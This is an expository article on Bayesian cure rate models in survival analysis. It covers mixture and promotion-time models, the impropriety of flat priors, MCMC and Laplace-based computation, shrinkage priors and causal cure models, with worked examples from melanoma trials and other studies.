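# Bayesian cure rate models and priors on the share that never has the event

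## Events that some will never have, and the two standard models

Cure rate models are statistical models of waiting times in populations where some members never have the event. Statisticians developed them in the 1940s and 1950s for cancer patients, some of whom never relapse after treatment, and the models have since spread to credit scoring and engineering reliability, as Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues note in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026).

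In the 1990s the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group ran E1690, a trial of interferon in melanoma patients at high risk of relapse. Yin and Ibrahim (2005), in *Cure rate models*, plotted the proportion still alive and free of relapse against years since randomisation for the 427 patients who had received either high-dose interferon or observation alone. Both curves have the typical shape for this kind of data, falling at first and then levelling off well above zero after about five years. The first report of the trial, *High- and low-dose interferon alfa-2b in high-risk melanoma* (2000), put the five-year relapse-free rate at 44% with high-dose interferon and 35% under observation. Ibrahim, Chen and Chu (2012), in *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, fitted a cure rate model to the same two groups and estimated that 44% of the interferon group and 32% of the observation group would never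 have the event, with 95% intervals of 37–50% and 24–40%. Median follow-up in the first report was 52 months, so the flat part of the curves after year five is based on fewer than half of the patients.

### Event times, censoring and the word "cured"

The event time T is the time from a fixed starting point to the event. In E1690 it runs from randomisation to relapse or death, whichever comes first. For someone who never has the event, T is infinite. Most studies stop before everyone's T is known. If a patient was last seen event-free at three years, the analyst knows only that T exceeds three years, and statisticians call that patient censored. The follow-up is how long the study observes its subjects.

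The survival function S(t) is the probability that T exceeds t. The curves for E1690 are Kaplan–Meier estimates of S(t). At each event time, the height of the curve falls by the fraction of patients then under observation who had the event, so censored patients count for as long as they were observed. The density f(t) is the rate at which S(t) falls, and the hazard h(t) = f(t)/S(t) is the event rate at time t among those who have not yet had the event.

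In ordinary survival analysis, the survival function S(t) eventually falls to zero, but in a cure rate model it falls to a positive number π. This number, the cured share, is the fraction of the population that will never have the event. The rest are susceptible, meaning they will eventually have it. Their event times follow the latency distribution, which has density f_u(t) and a survival function S_u(t) that falls to zero.

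"Cured" is an awkward word for E1690, because death counts as an event there and everyone eventually dies. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, object to the whole practice on this ground and cite a melanoma analysis by Ibrahim and co-workers as an example. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues accept the point about death but keep the models, reading π as the share of patients whose hazard becomes negligible after long enough follow-up. That seems a fair reading of a curve that flattens at year five, though it makes π a claim about the next stretch of years rather than about who will never have the event.

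Counting only relapses as events does not solve the problem, because patients who die first can no longer relapse. Putter and Andersen show the size of the effect in 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplantation, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. A cure model that treats those deaths as censoring gives relapse probabilities of 13% and 16% in the two age groups, compared with 11% and 14% from estimates that allow for the deaths.

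*Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of 26 methodological contributions, points out that a plateau does not prove that anyone is cured. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 event times from a population in which everyone eventually has the event, but with a hazard that rises and falls in waves. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, at a trough, the data passed the standard tests for a plateau and for sufficient follow-up. The fitted cured shares were 0.56 and 0.54 in two groups with identical true curves, although the true share was zero. When follow-up ended between 6 and 7, the estimates dropped to about 0.25. Putter and Andersen concede that such a hazard looks contrived. For melanoma, there is some outside support for a plateau, since relapse-free survival in E1684, an earlier trial of the same treatment, also began to flatten after five years.

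### The mixture cure model

Boag proposed the older of the two standard models in 1949, and Berkson and Gage refined it in 1952. It splits the population into two groups:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t)

The cured stay event-free with probability 1 and the susceptible with probability S_u(t). Suppose π = 0.4 and the susceptible relapse at a constant hazard of 0.5 a year, so that S_u(t) = exp(−0.5t). After one year, 61% of the susceptible are event-free, so the share of the whole population that is event-free is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.61, or about 76%. That share falls to 45% after five years and 40.4% after ten, close to its plateau of 40%.

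*Bayesian Inference of A Unified Estimand under Survival Models with Cure Fraction* (Li, Li and Chen, 2024) gives the population hazard as (1 − π)f_u(t) / [π + (1 − π)S_u(t)]. In the example, it falls from 0.30 a year at the start to 0.055 by year five. Each individual's hazard stays the same, but the population hazard falls because susceptible patients have the event and leave the group at risk. Of every 100 patients who began, about 45 are event-free at year five, and 40 of those are cured, though which 40 cannot be identified from the data.

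Membership in the two groups is fixed at time zero. *Cure models* (2026) questions this assumption for diseases in which a patient may become cured during follow-up, and develops a model in which people can move into the immune group over time.

### The promotion-time cure model

The second model starts from a mechanism for tumour recurrence. Yakovlev and colleagues introduced it in 1993, and Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha gave it a Bayesian form in 1999. Suppose that treatment leaves N cells capable of starting a new tumour. N is unobserved and varies from patient to patient. It follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent occurrences, with mean θ. The times the cells take to produce a detectable tumour are random and independent, with a common distribution function F(t), the probability that a given cell has produced one by time t. The patient relapses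 when the first detectable tumour appears.

A patient with k cells is event-free at time t only if all k are still silent, which has probability (1 − F(t))^k. The Poisson probability of k cells is e^(−θ)θ^k/k!. Summing the product over all k gives

S(t) = Σ e^(−θ) [θ(1 − F(t))]^k / k! = e^(−θ) · e^(θ(1 − F(t))) = exp(−θF(t))

Since F(t) rises to 1, the survival curve levels off at the cured share, exp(−θ), which is the probability that a patient has no such cells. The hazard is θf(t), where f is the density of F, so a patient with twice another's θ has twice the hazard at every moment. Many analysts want this property when they compare treatments, and the mixture model lacks it.

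For a cured share of 0.4, θ must be 0.916. Then 40% of patients have no dangerous cell, 37% have one, 17% have two and the remaining 7% have more. Let each cell act at a constant hazard of 0.5 a year, the same rate as for the susceptible patients above. The two models then give these proportions event-free:

| Years | Mixture model | Promotion-time model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 62.1% | 56.0% |
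| 5 | 44.9% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 40.4% | 40.2% |

The promotion-time curve is lower early on because some patients carry several cells, and the first of several tends to act sooner than a single cell would.

The cells serve only to motivate the formula, which can be used for any event with a finite expected number of hidden causes. Analysts also use it where nobody thinks such cells exist.

### How the two models connect

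Adding and subtracting exp(−θ) turns the second model into the first. Tong (2002), in *Bayesian Analysis and Applications of a Model for Survival Data*, sets out the algebra, following Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha:

exp(−θF(t)) = e^(−θ) + (1 − e^(−θ)) · [exp(−θF(t)) − e^(−θ)] / [1 − e^(−θ)]

The fraction on the right equals 1 at time zero and falls to 0, so it is a proper survival function. If we write S_u(t) for this fraction and π for e^(−θ), the line becomes π + (1 − π)S_u(t). But S_u(t) contains θ, so in a promotion-time model the timing of events among the susceptible depends on the size of the cured share.

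If the cells' hazard is 0.5 a year and the cured share is 40%, half of the susceptible patients are still event-free after one year. With the same hazard and a cured share of 10%, which raises θ to 2.3, only 34% of them are. More cells per patient means both fewer cured patients and earlier relapses among the others.

One can also rewrite any mixture model as a promotion-time model by solving for F(t), which will then depend on π. So one cannot use a single survival curve to tell the two models apart if their shapes are unrestricted. The difference is that, as the cured share varies, the analyst holds S_u(t) fixed in the mixture model and F(t) fixed in the promotion-time model. *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models* (2026) counts the link in the promotion-time model as an advantage because early event times then carry information about the cured share. This is correct provided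 the link is true of the population in question.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution expresses what the analyst knows about an unknown quantity such as π. The prior is that distribution before the data are observed. The likelihood is the probability (or density) of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown quantity. The posterior is the distribution after the data are observed, and it equals the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the total is 1.

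If doctors could follow ten patients for ever and four proved to be cured, the likelihood would be proportional to π⁴(1 − π)⁶, where π is the cured share. With a flat prior on π, constant between 0 and 1, the posterior mean is 5/12, or about 0.42. A sceptic who expected cures to be rare might start from a density proportional to (1 − π)⁸, with mean 0.1, and would end with a posterior mean of 0.25. With 400 cured out of 1,000, the same two priors would give posterior means of 0.400 and 0.397, so the choice between them matters little when cure status is known for many patients.

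Real studies provide less informative data because nobody observes a cure. In the mixture model, a patient with an event at time t contributes (1 − π)f_u(t) to the likelihood. A patient censored at t contributes π + (1 − π)S_u(t), because that patient may be cured or may be susceptible and not yet have had the event. In the promotion-time model, the contributions are θf(t)exp(−θF(t)) for an event and exp(−θF(t)) for a censored patient. The product over all patients rarely has a convenient form, so analysts explore the posterior by computer simulation.

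Analysts can also put a prior on which of the two models is right and update it with the data. Yin and Ibrahim built a family of models indexed by a number a, where a = 0 is the promotion-time model and a = 1 is the mixture model, and assigned a prior probability of 0.2 to each of five values of a. They then simulated data with a = 0.5. With 300 patients, the posterior probability averaged over 500 repetitions was 0.18 for the true value and 0.37 for the mixture model. With 2,000 patients, the probability for the true value rose only to 0.49. A trial the size of E1690 will seldom show which model is right.

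### Priors with infinite mass

Analysts usually want the cured share to vary with treatment, age or sex, which requires a scale with no upper or lower limit. The common choices are the log-odds of cure, β = ln(π/(1 − π)), in the mixture model and β = ln θ in the promotion-time model. Both can be any real number. With covariates, β becomes a sum of terms, each with its own coefficient.

A flat prior on β is a constant density over the whole real line. The area under it is infinite, so no rescaling can make it a probability distribution, and statisticians call such a prior improper. They still use flat priors because a constant density favours no value of β over another, so the posterior takes its shape from the likelihood alone. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that uninformative priors like this lead to results very close to those of non-Bayesian methods. The analyst also doesn't have to defend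 a prior opinion. An improper prior often does no harm. For example, if we measure a length once with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve, and put a flat prior on the true length, the posterior is a bell curve around the reading, with a finite area.

Whether a prior is flat, though, depends on the parameter. A flat prior on π between 0 and 1 is proper, but it gives θ = −ln π the density e^(−θ), which is far from flat. A flat prior on the log-odds gives π a density proportional to 1/[π(1 − π)], which increases without limit near 0 and 1.

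A prior with infinite total mass is a problem when the posterior's total mass is infinite too. Only a proper posterior, meaning one with finite total mass, supports any conclusion. If none of the ten patients followed for ever was cured, the likelihood is (1 − π)¹⁰. As the log-odds β go to minus infinity, π approaches zero and the likelihood approaches 1. Multiplying a flat prior on β by this likelihood therefore gives a curve with infinite area. The posterior is improper, so it has no mean, no 95% interval and no probability that π is below 5%.

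Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha proved in 1999, in a theorem that Tong restates, that flat priors on the coefficients for the cured share always give the mixture cure model an improper posterior, whatever the sample. A prior that the analyst meant as neutral may therefore leave no valid posterior. With the same flat priors, the promotion-time model has a proper posterior under mild conditions.

A proper prior avoids that difficulty because it always gives a posterior, but it may also decide the result if follow-up ends before the curve has flattened. A large cured share with quick events among the susceptible can then fit the data about as well as a small cured share with slow ones. The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across intellectual work generally, is an extreme case because there is only one waiting time, it is still censored, and there is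 no plateau to observe. In that setting π is one person's probability that the event will never happen, rather than a share of a population.

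## How the posterior is computed in each model

With a single unknown parameter, an analyst can find the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood at a few hundred values and rescaling. Real cure rate models often have ten or more parameters, and a grid with 100 values for each of ten parameters has 10²⁰ points. Analysts therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a sequence of parameter values by moving randomly from one to the next, so that in the long run the share of draws in each region matches its posterior probability. They discard the early draws, then use the average of π over the rest to estimate its posterior mean and the middle 95% of those values as a 95% interval.

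### Hidden labels in the mixture model

Let δ_i be 1 if subject i had the event at time t_i, and 0 if the subject was censored then. The likelihood of the mixture cure model is

L = Π [(1 − π) f_u(t_i)]^(δ_i) · [π + (1 − π) S_u(t_i)]^(1 − δ_i)

A computer can evaluate this instantly for any given parameter values. The posterior has no standard form because of the plus sign in the second bracket. Multiplying out the brackets for c censored subjects gives 2^c terms, one for each way of dividing them into cured and susceptible. Lázaro, Armero and Gómez-Rubio (2018), in *Approximate Bayesian inference for mixture cure models*, analysed 284 patients from the melanoma trial E1684, of whom 88 were censored, which would give 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, terms.

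The usual way round this is data augmentation, which treats the missing cure status as one more unknown. Give each subject a label z_i, equal to 1 for cured and 0 for susceptible. Anyone who had the event is susceptible, so only the labels of censored subjects are unknown. If we knew them all, the likelihood would be

L_c = Π π^(z_i) · [(1 − π) f_u(t_i)^(δ_i) S_u(t_i)^(1 − δ_i)]^(1 − z_i)

L_c no longer contains a sum, so it splits into two factors. If m of the n subjects are cured, the factor containing π is π^m (1 − π)^(n − m), the same form it would have if doctors could follow every patient indefinitely. The other factor is the likelihood of an ordinary survival analysis of the n − m susceptible subjects. Summing L_c over both possible labels of every censored subject gives L, so the labels change the computation but not the model.

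The labels have a simple distribution. The probability of being event-free at t is π + (1 − π)S_u(t), and the cured account for π of it, so by Bayes' theorem

P(cured, given event-free at t) = π / [π + (1 − π) S_u(t)]

The probability that a person who has not had the event is cured starts at π, the cured share, and rises towards 1 as event-free time passes. If π is 0.4 and the hazard among the susceptible is 0.5 a year, the probability is 0.52 after one event-free year and 0.89 after five.

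### One round of Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling is a form of MCMC that draws each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of all the others. One round for the mixture model has three steps.

1. For each censored subject, draw the label "cured" with the probability above, using the current π and S_u.
2. Count the cured labels, m, and draw a new π. The convenient prior here is a Beta distribution, with density proportional to π^(a−1)(1 − π)^(b−1). Multiplying it by π^m(1 − π)^(n−m) gives another Beta distribution, with a + m in place of a and b + n − m in place of b. The flat prior on π is the case a = b = 1.
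3. Draw new latency parameters, using only the subjects now labelled susceptible. Suppose that their hazard is a constant λ with a Gamma prior, whose density is proportional to λ^(g−1)e^(−rλ). If there were d events and the susceptible subjects were observed for W years in total, the new λ comes from a Gamma distribution with g + d and r + W in place of g and r.

Then the round starts again with the new values. Most published models need more elaborate versions of steps 2 and 3. If the cured share depends on treatment and age, for example, step 2 becomes a logistic regression of the labels on those covariates, and the coefficients have no standard distribution to draw from. They can be updated with a Metropolis–Hastings step, which in its simplest form proposes a value near the current one and compares the posterior densities at the two. If the proposed value has the higher density, the chain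 moves there. If its density is only a third as high, the chain moves with probability one third and otherwise stays at the current value.

### An example with 100 subjects

Suppose that 40 of 100 subjects have the event and the other 60 are all censored at time T. Suppose also that we know S_u(T) = 0.1, so 90% of susceptible subjects have the event by T.

If the sampler starts at π = 0.5, it labels each censored subject as cured with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.91, so the first step produces about 55 cured labels among the 60. If it produces exactly 55, the flat prior leads to a Beta(56, 46) distribution for π, whose mean is 0.549. If the draw from that distribution equals the mean, the sampler labels each censored subject as cured with probability 0.92 in the second round.

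We can check where this is heading, because the example is simple enough to solve directly. The likelihood as a function of π is

L(π) ∝ (1 − π)⁴⁰ (0.1 + 0.9π)⁶⁰

and it peaks at π = 1 − 0.4/0.9, or about 0.56. The 40 observed events are 90% of the susceptible, so there should be 44.4 susceptible subjects, 4.4 of them still waiting among the 60 censored. With the flat prior, the posterior mean is 0.553 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.66. A long run of the sampler would give the same answer.

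Successive draws of π have a correlation of only about 0.17 here, so the chain moves quickly. If S_u(T) were 0.5 instead, each label would be much less certain, and the correlation would be about 0.8. A thousand draws would then be roughly as informative as a hundred independent ones.

The example is easy because S_u(T) is known. When the sampler has to estimate it, the steps reinforce each other. Labeling more subjects as susceptible adds event-free years to the susceptible group, which lowers the estimated hazard and raises S_u(T), so the next iteration labels more subjects as susceptible. The chain can drift a long way before it turns back, and short follow-up makes the drift worse.

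### Hidden counts in the promotion-time model

In the promotion-time model, the hidden quantity is N_i, the Poisson number of dangerous cells in patient i. A patient censored at t contributes (1 − F(t))^(N_i), the probability that all of them are still silent. If the patient relapses at t, one of the N_i cells has acted at that moment and the other N_i − 1 are still silent, which has density N_i f(t)(1 − F(t))^(N_i − 1). The complete-data likelihood covers both cases:

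L_c = Π [N_i f(t_i)]^(δ_i) (1 − F(t_i))^(N_i − δ_i) · e^(−θ) θ^(N_i) / N_i!

To get back to the data we have, sum over every possible count. For a censored patient the sum is the survival function exp(−θF(t)). For a patient with an event, the factor N_i cancels against N_i! and leaves

Σ k f(t)(1 − F(t))^(k−1) e^(−θ) θ^k / k! = θ f(t) e^(−θ) Σ [θ(1 − F(t))]^(k−1) / (k−1)! = θ f(t) exp(−θF(t))

where k runs from 1 upwards. These are the two contributions to the likelihood of the promotion-time model:

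L = Π [θ f(t_i)]^(δ_i) exp(−θF(t_i))

The same algebra gives the distribution of the hidden counts N_i. The number of cells still silent in patient i at time t_i is Poisson with mean θ(1 − F(t_i)), whether or not the patient has relapsed. N_i equals this number, plus one if the patient has relapsed.

If θ has a Gamma prior, with density proportional to θ^(a−1)e^(−bθ), its posterior given the counts is also a Gamma, with parameters a + ΣN_i and b + n. This is because the likelihood given the counts contains θ only as θ^(ΣN_i)e^(−nθ), where ΣN_i is the total number of cells. With the counts summed out, the likelihood contains θ only as θ^d exp(−θΣF(t_i)), where d is the number of events, so the posterior given F is a Gamma with parameters a + d and b + ΣF(t_i). The mixture model has no equivalent of this second update, because its likelihood for censored subjects is a sum.

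For the same 100 subjects, with F(T) = 0.9 known and F averaging 0.4 over the 40 event times, ΣF(t_i) is 16 + 54 = 70. The likelihood peaks at θ = 40/70, which corresponds to a cured share of 0.565. A Gamma prior with a = b = 1 has density e^(−θ) and is equivalent to a flat prior on π. It gives a posterior mean of 0.564 for the cured share and a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.66, almost the same as in the mixture model.

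The counts are useful when F is unknown because, once the sampler has drawn them, each cell can be treated as a separate subject in an ordinary survival analysis. If the cells have a constant hazard, a patient with three cells who relapses at two years contributes one event and six cell-years, and the hazard has the same kind of Gamma update as the latency in the mixture model. With covariates, θ usually becomes exp(x_iβ) for patient i. The Gamma update for θ is then no longer available in general, and most analysts put normal priors on β and use Metropolis–Hastings steps.

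### Samplers that get stuck

A chain can take a long time to cross a flat region of the posterior, and it may never cross a deep valley between two peaks. Both problems arise in cure rate models, as Papastamoulis and Milienos (2023), in *Bayesian inference and cure rate modeling for event history data*, explain. They work with a general family of models:

S(t) = (1 + γϑ c^(γϑ) F(t)^κ)^(−1/γ)

where ϑ and κ are positive and c is the constant e^(1/e), about 1.44. At γ = −1 the formula gives a mixture model, and as γ approaches 0 it gives a promotion-time model. Different members of the family can fit the same data almost equally well, so the posterior tends to have several peaks. Without covariates, two different sets of parameters can even produce exactly the same survival curve. Papastamoulis and Milienos therefore require at least one continuous covariate with a real effect on ϑ.

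One study simulated 500 subjects from a cure rate model and ran a standard sampler four times from random starting points. Two of the four chains stayed on a minor peak of the posterior. An analyst who had run only one chain could easily have reported that peak instead of the main one.

Their remedy is Metropolis-coupled MCMC, which runs several chains side by side. One chain samples the real posterior, and the others sample "heated" versions, in which the posterior density is raised to a power h between 0 and 1. Heating flattens the surface. If a peak is 1,000 times as high as the valley next to it, then at h = 0.25 it is less than six times as high, and a chain can cross. At intervals the algorithm proposes that two neighbouring chains exchange positions, and it accepts or rejects the exchange by a Metropolis–Hastings rule that preserves each chain's target distribution. These exchanges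 let the unheated chain, the only one used for inference, reach peaks that it would not find alone. With 16 coupled chains, all four runs on the same simulated data agreed.

Papastamoulis and Milienos also compared the method with the EM algorithm, which looks for the maximum of the likelihood. EM alternates between computing each subject's probability of being cured and re-estimating the parameters, much like a Gibbs sampler without the randomness. The simulated samples had 500 to 5,000 subjects, with cured shares from 0 to 60%. The Bayesian estimates had smaller average errors, even though EM had 45 random starts on each dataset. A prior that discouraged large coefficients did better than a vague one at 500 subjects, but the two were almost equal at 2,000.

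Their real data came from 5,000 people released from prison in Iowa, 1,895 of whom went back to prison during three years of follow-up. The posterior 95% interval for γ ran from −3.58 to 0.43, which includes the values that give the mixture model and the promotion-time model. Even a sample more than ten times the size of E1690 did not show which model was closer to the truth.

The fraction of rounds in which a person has the label "cured" estimates that person's probability of never returning to prison. Papastamoulis and Milienos asked how many people they could declare cured while keeping the expected share of mistakes below a limit. They could name 2 of the 3,105 with a limit of 5%, 932 with 8%, and 2,465 with 10%. So according to the model, most of these people had roughly a 90% chance of being cured, and hardly any had a much higher one. These figures depend on the fitted latency distribution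 accurately describing returns to prison after year three, for which the study had no data.

### Software

In *bayesCureRateModel*, Papastamoulis and Milienos (2024) reviewed the R packages for cure models and found few Bayesian methods, if any. Their package of the same name applies the coupled chains to the general family. Users can choose among Weibull, Gompertz, log-logistic and several other forms for F, or supply their own. By default, each regression coefficient has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100, which is less neutral for the cured share than it looks.

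General-purpose programs such as Stan and BUGS can also fit cure models, and the user only has to write down the likelihood and the priors. Papastamoulis and Milienos warn that such programs may settle on a minor peak of the posterior, and that Stan does not allow discrete unknowns such as the cure labels. The user can easily avoid the second problem by giving Stan the likelihood L, in which the labels are already summed out, and then computing each subject's probability of being cured from the formula π/[π + (1 − π)S_u(t)]. Summing out the labels does not remove the extra peaks, so it is still worth running several chains from scattered starting points.

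### Approximations that avoid long chains

A faster approach, the Laplace approximation, replaces the posterior with a normal distribution whose log density peaks at the same point as the log posterior and has the same curvature there. For the mixture model with 100 subjects, this gives a mean of 0.556 and a standard deviation of 0.054. The resulting 95% interval, 0.45 to 0.66, matches the exact interval to two decimals.

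Gressani, Faes and Hens (2021), in *Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model*, built a complete method on this idea. They write the logarithm of the baseline hazard as a weighted sum of B-splines, which are smooth, overlapping bumps. The prior penalises large differences between neighbouring weights, which keeps the curve from following noise in the data. For a given penalty strength, a Laplace approximation uses a normal distribution to approximate the joint posterior of the weights and regression coefficients. The algorithm searches for the most probable penalty strength and reports the normal distribution at that value. The method draws no samples and produces survival curves and intervals for the cured share in seconds.

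The approximation is fast, but a single bell curve cannot represent two separate peaks or a long curved ridge. Gressani and colleagues also fix the spline's last weight so that the estimated survival of the susceptible falls smoothly to zero near the end of follow-up. Their model therefore treats anyone still event-free at that point as almost certainly cured. This assumption is reasonable when the survival curve has been flat for years, but if follow-up ended early, it would presuppose the answer to the main question, which is what share is cured.

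Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) applies related approximations to a wide class of regression models, but it cannot fit a mixture directly. Lázaro and colleagues worked around this by fixing the cure labels, which separates the model into a logistic regression and a survival regression, both of which INLA can fit. Their algorithm draws labels for the censored subjects, fits the two regressions with INLA, and uses the most probable parameter values to draw new labels.

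For E1684 they compared this with ordinary MCMC. The estimated cured shares for patients of average age were as follows.

| Group | INLA with label draws | MCMC |
|---|---|---|
| Men, observation | 24.2% | 23.1% |
| Men, interferon | 36.3% | 34.5% |
| Women, observation | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Women, interferon | 38.2% | 35.8% |

The differences are small compared with the posterior standard deviations of 4 to 6 percentage points, but all four go in the same direction. The regression coefficients from the two methods agree more closely than the shares do. A likely reason is that Lázaro and colleagues computed the INLA shares from the single most probable set of labels instead of averaging over many sets.

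INLA took 500 rounds, while the MCMC run had three chains of 100,000 steps each. MCMC was still slightly faster on a dataset of this size, because every INLA round fits two complete regression models.

### Shrinkage priors for many covariates

Modern clinical datasets may record hundreds of covariates per patient, and normal priors with large variances then allow many coefficients to fit noise. Kızılaslan and Vitelli (2025), in *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models*, use shrinkage priors in the style of the Bayesian lasso for both the cured share and the latency distribution. Each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ²τ_j², where τ_j² is specific to that coefficient and has an exponential prior. Averaged over τ_j², the prior on the coefficient has a sharp peak at zero and fairly heavy tails, so it shrinks weak effects strongly towards zero and large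 ones less. The baseline hazard is constant within each of J time intervals.

In one of their simulations, two covariates affected both parts of the model and about 35% of subjects were cured. They generated 500 datasets at each sample size and fitted them in Stan with shrinkage priors and with ordinary normal priors. One of the coefficients governing cure had a true value of 0.5. With 300 subjects, its average estimate was 0.41 under the shrinkage prior and 0.50 under the normal prior, with average posterior standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.25. With 1,000 subjects, the average estimate was 0.46 under the shrinkage prior and 0.49 under the normal prior. Estimates of the cured share were within about one percentage point of the true value under both priors.

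With few covariates, shrinkage adds some bias but reduces spread. It should help more with many covariates, but none of these simulations had more than seven.

Kızılaslan and Vitelli also wrote their own sampler, but its prior makes the posterior improper. The prior gives the common scale σ² the density 1/σ², which has infinite area near zero. As σ² approaches zero, all the coefficients it controls are forced to zero too, and the likelihood there is positive, so the posterior also has infinite area near zero. The sampler runs without an error message because each step draws from a proper distribution. The Stan version avoids the problem by making σ² uniform between 0 and 1,000.

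For 417 patients from E1690, both versions estimate that 39% are cured, with a 95% interval of 34–45% in Stan. They differ more on how interferon affects the timing of the event among susceptible patients. The posterior standard deviation of that effect is 0.026 in the authors' sampler and 0.106 in Stan. The authors present their narrower intervals as a gain in precision over earlier analyses, but an improper posterior with excess mass at zero would also produce narrow intervals, so the Stan figures are safer to rely on.

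A single constant hazard fitted the E1690 data best. Letting the hazard differ across four intervals raised the posterior standard deviation of the cured share in Stan from 0.027 to 0.034, because slow relapses are harder to tell from cures when the hazard can change late in follow-up.

### Causal comparisons between treatments

In a randomised trial, the difference in cured shares between the two arms is a fair estimate of the treatment's effect, but comparing event times among susceptible patients does not give a fair estimate, because the treatment may have changed who is susceptible. If a drug cures the milder cases, the susceptible patients in the drug arm will be sicker on average than those in the control arm, and the drug may appear to make relapses happen sooner.

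Torrini, Amico and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models*, deal with this by dividing patients into four hidden groups: those who would be cured under both treatments, under neither, only under the new treatment (the "protected"), or only under the control (the "harmed"). The effect on timing is then a comparison within the group that neither treatment would cure, whose membership does not depend on the treatment received. In the likelihood, a censored patient contributes a sum over all four groups, rather than the two in the ordinary mixture model. Torrini and colleagues fit the model in Stan.

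A simulation study compared the Bayesian method with an earlier one on 100 datasets in each of four scenarios. The earlier method needs a covariate that affects who is cured but not when events happen. With 2,000 patients and every assumption satisfied, the methods performed about equally well. With 200 patients, the Bayesian estimates varied less, and they were also more robust when the covariate did not meet its condition. Neither method was robust when the same population contained both protected and harmed patients in a way the models ruled out.

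Torrini and colleagues applied the model to a French trial of 293 patients with breathing failure after abdominal surgery, of whom 148 received non-invasive ventilation and 145 standard oxygen. The event was reintubation or death within 30 days. The researchers counted patients who left hospital without the event as cured, so some of the cure labels were observed directly. They estimated that 53% of patients would avoid the event whichever treatment they received, and 44% would have it under both. In the second group, ventilation delayed the event by an estimated average of 1.27 days over the 30-day period (95% interval −0.76 to 3.82).

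Ventilation raised the cured share by an estimated 3 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 10. The main analysis assumes that ventilation harms nobody, so the difference in cured shares equals the size of the protected group and cannot be negative. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not by itself evidence of a benefit. Torrini and colleagues also ran the model without the no-harm assumption and describe their conclusions as quite robust. They note that a proper prior yields a posterior even when the data cannot fully separate the four groups, though how the probability is divided among those groups then depends partly on the prior.

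## Flat and very wide priors in the mixture cure model

The mixture cure model usually relates the cured share to covariates through π_i = G(x_iβ), where x_i lists the covariates of subject i, β is the coefficient vector and G is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1. Most analysts take G to be the logistic function, which makes x_iβ the log-odds of cure. According to a 1999 theorem of Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha, as Tong quotes it, a flat prior on β makes the posterior improper for every such G, even when the prior on the latency parameters is proper. Tong omits the proof, but a short argument proves the result when the regression has only an intercept.

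### Why the posterior mass is infinite

Let β be a single number with π = G(β), let γ stand for the latency parameters, and suppose that d subjects have had the event. Compare the likelihood of the mixture model with that of an ordinary survival model in which everyone is susceptible:

L₀(γ) = Π f_u(t_i)^(δ_i) S_u(t_i)^(1 − δ_i)

A subject with an event contributes (1 − π)f_u(t) to the mixture likelihood, which is 1 − π times the contribution to L₀. A censored subject contributes π + (1 − π)S_u(t). This equals S_u(t) + π(1 − S_u(t)), so it is never less than S_u(t). Multiplying over all subjects gives

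L(β, γ) ≥ (1 − π)^d L₀(γ)

Let b be the value of β at which the cured share is one half. For every β below b, 1 − π is at least ½, so the likelihood is at least L₀(γ)/2^d. Averaging L₀ over the latency prior gives a positive number M. The posterior mass below b is therefore infinite, because it is at least M/2^d times the length of a half-line.

As β goes to minus infinity, the cured share goes to zero and the model becomes an ordinary survival model. The likelihood approaches a positive limit, because every censored subject could be susceptible but slow to have the event. Under a flat prior on β, the likelihood therefore integrates to infinity and the posterior is improper. A better latency prior changes only the value of the limit, so the posterior remains improper.

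The same argument works with covariates if the model has an intercept. If the other coefficients stay between −1 and 1 while the intercept falls, every subject's cured share eventually drops below one half. The region where this holds has infinite volume, and the bound applies throughout it.

Adding data from an earlier trial through a power prior does not make the posterior proper either. A power prior multiplies an initial prior by the likelihood of the earlier data raised to a power a0 between 0 and 1. Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha's companion theorem, also in Tong, states that if the initial prior on β is flat, the power prior in the mixture model is improper, and so is the posterior that combines it with the current data. The likelihood of the earlier data, like that of the current data, stays above a positive bound as β falls. This remains true when it is raised to the power a0 and multiplied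 by the current likelihood.

### Which priors and data escape

The theorem concerns a density that is constant in β. A flat prior on π itself is proper, and with a proper latency prior it always gives a proper posterior. The flat prior on the log-odds has density 1/[π(1 − π)] on the scale of π. Statisticians call it the Haldane prior, after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed it in 1932.

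The Haldane prior is usable for an ordinary proportion. If doctors knew that m of n patients were cured, the posterior density would be proportional to π^(m−1)(1 − π)^(n−m−1), which has a finite area if there is at least one patient of each kind. A known cure contributes a factor π that cancels the infinite peak at 0, and a known event contributes a factor 1 − π that cancels the one at 1. In the mixture cure model, the events still cancel the peak at 1, but the peak at 0 remains because nobody is ever seen to be cured.

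The theorem therefore does not apply to studies that observe some cures, such as the French ventilation trial. In a model without covariates, the posterior under the Haldane prior is proper if the latency prior is proper and the data include at least one known cure and one event.

A regression with no intercept can also avoid the problem. With a single covariate coded +1 in one group and −1 in the other, any change in β that lowers the cured share in one group raises it in the other. If both groups have events, the likelihood falls to zero as β goes to either positive or negative infinity. Tong states no exception for this case, but few analysts leave out the intercept.

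The promotion-time model also avoids an improper posterior under mild conditions, and Yin and Ibrahim (2005), in *A General Class of Bayesian Survival Models*, count this in its favour. Tong goes further and calls the impropriety a crucial drawback of the mixture model. That seems too harsh. The floor under the mixture model's likelihood is correct, because no finite follow-up can rule out a cured share of zero, and the infinite mass comes from the prior.

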